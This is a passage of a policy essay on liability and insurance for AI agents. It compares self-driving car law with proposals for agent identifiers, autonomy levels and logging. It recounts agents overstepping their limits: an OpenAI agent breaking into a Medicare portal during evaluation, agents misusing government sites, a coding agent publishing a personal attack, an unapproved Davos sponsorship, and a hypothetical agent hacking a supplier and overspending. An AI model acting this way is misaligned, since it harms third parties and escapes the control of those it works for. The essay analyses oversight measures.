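Some companies have begun to sell cover anyway. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty AI tools. It could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85% and a customer sued. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched the same year, has agents tested against its own safety standard before they qualify for cover. The voice-software company ElevenLabs announced in early 2026 that it had insured its agents this way.

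Other insurers have been excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest of them won't pay even for injuries caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors. A firm that bought its policy years ago may therefore lose cover for its agents at the next renewal without noticing.

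Even without an exclusion, the florist would have trouble getting her insurance to cover a bad lease signed by her own software. Her shop's liability policy pays if a customer slips on a wet floor, and a cyber policy might pay if a hacker got into her accounts, but the lease involves neither an injury nor a hack.

Her loss is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that doesn't follow from injury or property damage, and such losses are hard to insure. A broken leg has a fairly predictable cost, but an agent with access to a bank account can lose £50 or £5 million within a minute. Insurers would also find it hard to tell a malfunction from a bad bargain. If a policy covered every purchase that an agent shouldn't have made, a business could keep the good deals and claim for the rest. An insurer can reduce this problem by covering only breaches of written limits, such as a ban on contracts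 longer than a year, and by making the customer bear part of each loss.

Correlated failures are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of losing £50,000 through its agent. The expected annual loss is £500 per shop, or £500,000 in total. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, and more than 20 less than once in 500 years, so it can run this business safely with about £1 million.

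Now suppose all the shops use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a bad update makes every agent fail at once. The expected loss is still £500 per shop, but in one year out of 100 the insurer owes £50 million. It would need 50 times as much money in reserve, and the shops would pay for that through higher premiums. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in 2025 that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not one AI failure that caused 10,000 losses together.

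A faulty update could also affect a whole fleet of cars, but the crashes would happen one at a time, and a regulator could suspend the fleet after the first few. By contrast, a thousand agents can each sign a lease overnight, before anyone notices. An insurer could protect itself by capping its total payout for any one model, but the florist's cover might then run out if thousands of other shops claimed at the same time.

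## Which constructions fit AI agents

Regulators can hold somebody responsible for a self-driving car partly because of certain practical features. The car has a number plate and drives itself only in certain conditions. An authority approves it before use, and it can pull over when something goes wrong. One company usually controls its software, and the regulator can get the records. AI agents could have nearly all of these features, and some are easier to provide in software than in a vehicle, but hardly any law requires them.

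### What vehicles have and agents lack

Police can trace a car's keeper from its number plate, and a ship carries its name and home port on the stern. But an AI agent may run for four minutes in hundreds of copies, and the website it visits receives only page requests, so the site's owner has no equivalent of a plate to trace. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the research lab Transluce had found AI agents misusing the sites of the US Justice and Commerce Departments and several states. Transluce had been investigating OpenAI's agents, but it couldn't clearly attribute some of this activity to OpenAI.

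An agent's operational design domain can be more exact than a car's, because a payment system can refuse every order over $500 and every seller who isn't on a list, whereas nobody can keep fog off a motorway. Developers already build such limits into programming agents, which may have to ask permission before they run a command or use the network. In *Acting with AI*, a proposal for the American law on compensating harm, Yao (2026) points out that these checks deal with technical risk and calls for similar ones before an agent makes a large financial commitment or publishes a factual claim about somebody. An agent with an unrestricted web browser has no such limits, so its domain is more or less the whole internet.

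Nobody has to approve an agent before a customer uses it, so the florist had only an advert to rely on, unlike a British user-in-charge. Interface concludes that developers must explain more clearly what an agent can do, and that users must take more care in choosing one. A bank can take that care much more easily than a florist can.

Stopping is usually safer for an agent than for a car, since a purchasing agent that halts only stops buying things and doesn't create a hazard as a car does when it halts in a motorway lane. But some jobs, such as moving a company's files, are dangerous to leave half done, and stopping an agent doesn't cancel a contract it has signed. To stop an agent, somebody also has to remember that it is running. Yao describes agents that wake up on a schedule and send messages through several services, and doubts that a permission granted at setup has much effect once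 such an agent has been acting for some time.

Waymo builds its driving system, runs the cars and controls the remote assistance, but a typical business agent combines a model from one company, connecting software from another and settings from a third. Interface would group everyone on the building side together as the "developer" and often hold them jointly responsible, which spares an injured person from having to work out which of them made the mistake. However, a two-person company that wrote a calendar plug-in might have to pay for a fault in somebody else's model.

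Records may be the agent's best feature. An agent works mostly in text, so its log can include every instruction, web page and payment, far more than a car's record of handovers. But the company that keeps the log often has the most to lose from it. Yao suggests that courts treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and that they may shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the logging.

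### Open weights, chains and borders

An open-weight model is published by its developer for anyone to download and run. After that, the developer can't see what people do with it, update their copies or switch them off. It therefore makes little sense for the original developer to answer for every later use, just as a carmaker that gave away its driving software for use in any car couldn't promise how those cars would drive.

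Under the British Act, a driving system gets no authorisation unless a company vouches for it, and without authorisation the person in the driving seat remains the driver. A similar rule could be a sensible default for open-weight agents. Whoever runs one would answer for it as if she had built it, unless a company had tested that version with those tools and agreed to take responsibility. The developer would still answer for false statements about what it released. The rule would be weak against someone who runs an agent anonymously and has no money. The owner of an unregistered car may also have no money, but is easier to find because the police will eventually see the car on the road.

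Chains of agents make both control and evidence harder to trace. A firm's purchasing agent might hire one agent to search for sellers and another to negotiate, each from a different company. Interface expects such delegation to increase the number of parties who might be connected to a harm, and Yao expects more complicated logs. Transport law offers a useful model in the licensed operator that remains responsible for its contractors. The business that started the chain could be responsible to outsiders for the whole chain, then recover from whichever company was at fault.

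When an agent delegates to other agents, the limit also has to apply to the firm's total spending, in a system that none of the agents can change. Otherwise, an agent with a $10,000 budget could pass the same limit on to six others, and the firm could end up owing $60,000 even though each of them obeyed its instructions.

British police can stop a self-driving car on a British road because it is physically in Britain. A ship may be anywhere, but its flag state has a duty to control it. An AI agent has no flag state, and it can act on a computer in a country where neither its developer nor its user has an office. Most countries' strongest tool is control over access to their market. For example, Australia's planned AI standards would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate there, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).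 That gives a company with Australian customers a good reason to comply, but it won't influence somebody abroad who runs an open-weight agent and sells nothing in Australia.

### Number plates for agents

Several proposals would give agents an identifier that can be traced to an answerable person. Interface's suggestions include "agent IDs" and registries. It borrows the concept of visibility from the researcher Alan Chan and colleagues, who define it as knowing "when, where, how, and by whom certain agents are being used". The digital key for AI-run companies and the credentials that expire when an agent loses its owner are more detailed proposals of this kind.

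An agent booking a hotel room would present a credential, and the hotel's software would check with the issuer that it was genuine and still valid. The credential should be traceable to the firm responsible for the agent, because the model's name alone wouldn't identify that firm. Like a number plate, it needn't show the responsible party's name to everyone, since the hotel needs the name only if something goes wrong. This privacy matters most for personal assistants, whose users may not want every shop to know who they are.

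An identifier is less helpful when an agent breaks into a computer, because intruders don't identify themselves. A company could reduce that problem by attaching the identifier to all traffic leaving the machines its agents run on, so that the agents couldn't omit it. Large developers could do this fairly easily, but people running open-weight models at home might not bother. Websites could respond by letting unidentified agents only read public pages.

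An identifier only helps the victim find someone to contact. The next two proposals concern how much of the blame belongs to that person.

### Five levels of autonomy

In a proposal that Interface published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, Smakman, Soder and their co-authors took the British Act as their model. They sorted AI agents into five levels based on how general an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and websites it can reach. At Levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user is mostly liable. At Level 5, an agent pursues open-ended goals, people have few chances to intervene, and the developer bears more of the liability.

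The proposal is inconsistent about the levels in between. In its summary, responsibility begins to move to developers at Level 3, but in the fuller discussion the user is still responsible at that level.

Levels could help a court decide what care to expect from each party. It could reasonably expect a user who approves every payment to read the amounts, but not a user who can only set a goal. Levels could also help legislators decide where to impose strict liability. Interface thinks Levels 1 to 3 are probably not dangerous enough to justify it, and Level 5 might be. For Level 4, the answer would depend on whether safeguards, such as a limited list of websites and human sign-off for payments, reduced the risk enough.

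Interface wants users to remain partly responsible even at Level 5, because they might otherwise deploy highly autonomous agents carelessly. It also accepts that measuring an agent's autonomy is an unsolved research problem.

The British Act avoids much of this difficulty because it draws only one line, and the government decides in advance which side a feature falls on. If there were five levels and no authority to assign them, the developer and the customer would argue about the level after the money was lost. A developer might also add an approval button, call its agent Level 3, and leave the liability with a user who clicks "yes" every 8 seconds. Interface hopes that levels will encourage developers to build better controls, but this will work only if the level depends on whether people can actually use those controls.

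A more basic objection is that an agent has no fixed level. An office manager may ask her agent to reorder toner from the usual shop at the usual price, which is a Level 1 or 2 task. If she then asks it to find ways to cut the firm's printing costs, it may start negotiating with strangers, so a single label on the product can't be right for both tasks.

The answer is to assign a level of autonomy to each task rather than to the whole agent. Cars already work this way, since the same car may drive itself on a dry motorway but need a driver on the road leading to it. Yao would similarly have courts classify the harmful step instead of the whole incident. In one of Yao's examples, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The agent's operator had let it fix bugs and write a blog with little supervision.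 Yao would consider separately the decision to delegate, the writing of the attack and its publication.

This answers the objection in principle, but it is easier to apply to a car, where someone switches on the self-driving feature and the car records the time. An agent can move from reordering toner to renegotiating a lease without anyone pressing anything, so the software would have to record each time the agent gained a new permission or took on a new kind of task.

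### Finding the step that went wrong

Yao doubts that the law should look for a single responsible party at all. People tend to blame either the user, on the theory that the AI is a tool, or the company that built it, on the theory that the AI is a product. Yao would have courts read the log, find the step at which the agent departed from the job it had been given, and ask who should have prevented that step. The answer depends on how the person and the agent were working together:

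- If the person controlled each step, as with a search engine, the AI was a tool and ordinary product law applies.
- If the person set a goal and the agent chose the means, she was like the client of an independent contractor. She generally doesn't answer for means that she neither controlled nor approved.
- If the agent gave advice and the person acted on it, she had to check it as a professional checks a consultant's work. The developer shares the blame if the software hid how uncertain the advice was.
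- If the agent took up an aim that nobody had given it, it resembled an employee who abandons his work for an outing of his own. The user isn't liable, and the developer answers for a defective design.

A case from Davos illustrates the second category. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report that Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

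Sponsorship was a way of getting into Davos, so the agent was still pursuing Heyneman's goal, but he never approved that method. Yao would therefore ask whether the software had a spending cap or requested confirmation before large commitments. If it had neither safeguard, the developer or deployer may be liable. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

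The comparison with a contractor is imperfect because software can't pay for the harm it does, as a human contractor would. Yao therefore moves the liability to the companies that gave the agent its powers. That is a reasonable policy, but it goes beyond what contractor law requires. Yao's method also needs a full log and perhaps a trial, and an injured person may not be able to wait that long. Yao accepts that insurance or a compensation fund may sometimes have to pay. Britain's rule that a car's insurer pays first would fit well with this account.

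Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. An agent should ask before any high-risk action, show how certain it is and where its information comes from, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. A judge can find out whether an agent has these features without understanding how the model works. But people may approve requests out of habit, as Yao concedes, so a confirmation box could meet the standard and protect hardly anyone.

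Singapore has put similar ideas into official guidance. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that they restrict an agent's tools and data in advance, choose the points at which a human must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who use it. The deploying organisation stays accountable. This is roughly the principal's responsibility with some of a fleet operator's duties added, and it gives a small firm a useful checklist. But the framework is voluntary, so a firm doesn't have to prove that it has followed it.

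### A $60,000 order

Suppose a sign-making firm with nine employees uses an AI agent to buy materials. The owner tells it to order vinyl film and spend no more than $10,000. That night, the agent gets into a supplier's stock system through a forgotten test account and reads the prices its customers pay. It uses those prices to bargain with a wholesaler, gets a large bulk discount, and commits the firm to $60,000 of film on credit. The wholesaler wants to be paid, and the supplier, which never sold the firm anything, spends $15,000 on specialists to find out what the intruder saw.

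The table applies each of the five constructions as if a legislature had adopted it for AI agents.

| Construction | Who answers | What they had to prove beforehand | Who pays | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named human in command | The employee in charge of the agent | That she is trained and can monitor and stop it | The firm, as her employer, though she may lose her certificate | She was asleep, and the break-in took seconds |
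| The company behind the system | The developer | That the agent buys as safely and lawfully as a careful and competent human buyer | The firm pays the wholesaler and claims the excess from the developer, which also pays the supplier | The developer may blame the firm's settings, and an open-weight model may have no company behind it |
| A licensed operator | The company that oversees the agent for the firm | Good repute, sound finances, and staff who can respond at any hour | The firm pays the wholesaler, and the operator pays for whatever its poor oversight caused | The order was binding before anyone could respond, and oversight may cost more than a small firm saves |
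| The system itself | The agent in name, with an owner or an AI-run company behind it | Perhaps only a declaration that it can obey the law | The owner, or the AI-run company from its own assets | The company may have no assets, or the statute may not name anyone to pay |
| The principal | The firm | Nothing | The firm pays the wholesaler, and pays the supplier too if a court treats the agent like a clerk | The firm may go bankrupt, and its contract may cap what it can recover from the developer |

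In most of the rows, the wholesaler can demand payment from the firm, because it made a contract with the firm and couldn't see the $10,000 limit. The construction mainly affects who reimburses the firm afterwards. If the wholesaler had known how little the firm normally bought, its position would be weaker, like that of the café's usual coffee supplier.

The choice of construction matters a great deal to the supplier, because if only the principal is responsible, the supplier has to find a legal ground for suing a firm it has never dealt with. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows some victims to recover the cost of an investigation, but it requires intentional access, and nobody at the firm intended any access. The developer is also much better placed to prevent a break-in. It is reasonable to expect the owner of a sign-making firm to set a spending limit,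 but not to expect her to forbid the agent to break into other people's computers.

Under Yao's questions, both the break-in and the order would count as unapproved means to an approved end. This is slightly surprising for the break-in, which looks like the clearest case of an agent acting on its own, but the agent did it to get cheaper film, which was the firm's goal. The court would ask what limits the software had and whether the firm had loosened them.

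Who should bear the excess depends on how the limit worked. If the owner could only type "$10,000" into an instruction box, the agent could ignore it, and the company that supplied the agent should bear most of the excess. If the company offered a lock that blocked all commitments above that sum and the owner turned it off to save time, she should bear more. A limit on the firm's payment card wouldn't have helped, because the agent bought on credit.

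The best result probably combines two rows. The firm should owe the wholesaler the $60,000, for the same reason that the florist's lease should bind her. The developer should pay the supplier, and reimburse the firm for the loss above $10,000 unless the firm removed a working limit. That loss may be much less than $50,000 if the firm can use or resell the film. Compulsory insurance would protect the supplier if the developer couldn't pay.

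### The Medicare breach

A real case from June 2026 tests the table differently. OpenAI had asked one of its agents to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

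It was unusually easy to tell who controlled the agent. OpenAI said in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that the access happened "during internal training and evaluation". It had built the model, set the task and run the agent without the usual safeguards of its public models, and there was no customer to share the blame. OpenAI was the company behind the system, the operator and the principal, so the answer is the same in three rows of the table.

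A named human supervisor would have added little, because there were too many runs for one person to watch. The supervisor could have been awake, since the break-in happened between about four and five in the morning in eastern Australia, which was late morning on a working day in California. But the review that later found the break-in covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Looking at just one billion of them for one second each would take a person nearly 32 years without a break.

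The old duty to stop and report failed in this case. The agent broke in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, and waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia. It then sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email about a day and a half later in a routine check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator didn't hear about the incident until 92 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 83 of those days to tell anyone in the Australian government, and the remaining nine were mostly the government's own delay.

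A rule for AI agents similar to California's 72-hour deadline for police notices would need to name an office that receives reports at any hour, since a fast report is of little use if nobody reads it. It would also need to define when the reporting period begins. If the period begins when a company discovers an incident, a company that rarely checks its logs can delay as long as it likes, so the rule should be paired with a duty to check for incidents.

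The government announced its response on 10 November. It plans an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach safety and security obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). It also accepted all 18 recommendations from an official review. One suggests a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop an AI model that causes harm, if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent that harm.

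These are still plans. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the published review recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines but creates no new duty. The legislation is due in 2027. ABC News reported that it isn't clear whether the breach broke any existing Australian law. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't directly answer when a journalist asked whether that was why OpenAI had avoided charges.

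The suggested offence would fit the Medicare breach well, because it doesn't depend on anyone at the company intending a break-in. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would fit the sign-making firm less well because, as described, it applies to the company that develops the model. It might not cover a deployer that removed the safeguards from an open-weight model.

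Albanese called the direct effects minor, so we can learn little from the case about who would pay for a large loss. The Australian government learned whose agent was involved because OpenAI told it, but not every victim would be told. Some of the activity that Transluce found on American government sites still had no clear owner.

### Assistants, business agents and developers' fleets

No single construction suits all AI agents, because the people who use them have such different amounts of control.

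Someone who uses a personal assistant on his phone is much like the user-in-charge of a self-driving car. If he asks it to renew his car insurance and it also cancels his breakdown cover, he chose the renewal but had no practical way to prevent the cancellation. He should answer for the goals he sets and the information he gives, and the developer should answer for how the assistant pursues those goals. The developer should also reimburse him if the assistant spends more than he allowed. For this to work as it does in the British Act, assistants that can spend money would need independent testing before going on sale.

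The principal's responsibility fits a business that, like the bakery, sets its own agents' limits and keeps the savings. The business should also take on some of a fleet operator's duties, such as keeping a list of its agents, storing their logs, and making sure somebody can stop them at any hour. A named employee is useful for that last job, as long as the law doesn't make her pay the damages.

Requiring every business with an agent to hold a licence would be excessive. A licence would make more sense for a company whose 4,000 agents handle other people's savings or medical records, because the people those agents harm may never have chosen to deal with the company. A nine-person firm that rents a ready-made agent has little more control than the man with the phone, and the developer should answer to the firm in much the same way.

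A fleet of AI agents run by its developer is the closest match to driverless taxis. One company controls the model, the tools, the instructions and the logs, and it can stop every copy at once. The law could reasonably require that company to meet the tests for both the company behind a self-driving system and a licensed operator. The company could also nominate an individual to answer for its safety information, as in Britain.

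Approval before use is harder for agents, because a developer has to run an unfinished agent to find out what it does. Transport regulators had the same problem with experimental cars, and California required testing in stages, starting with a safety driver in the car. The equivalent for agents would be to train and test them on copies of websites, and to require a permit, live monitoring and an identifier before an unfinished agent goes on the open internet. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an unfinished agent running on the open internet with no identifier and no live monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company was reviewing its agents' internet access during training and evaluation, according to Huamani and Burke.
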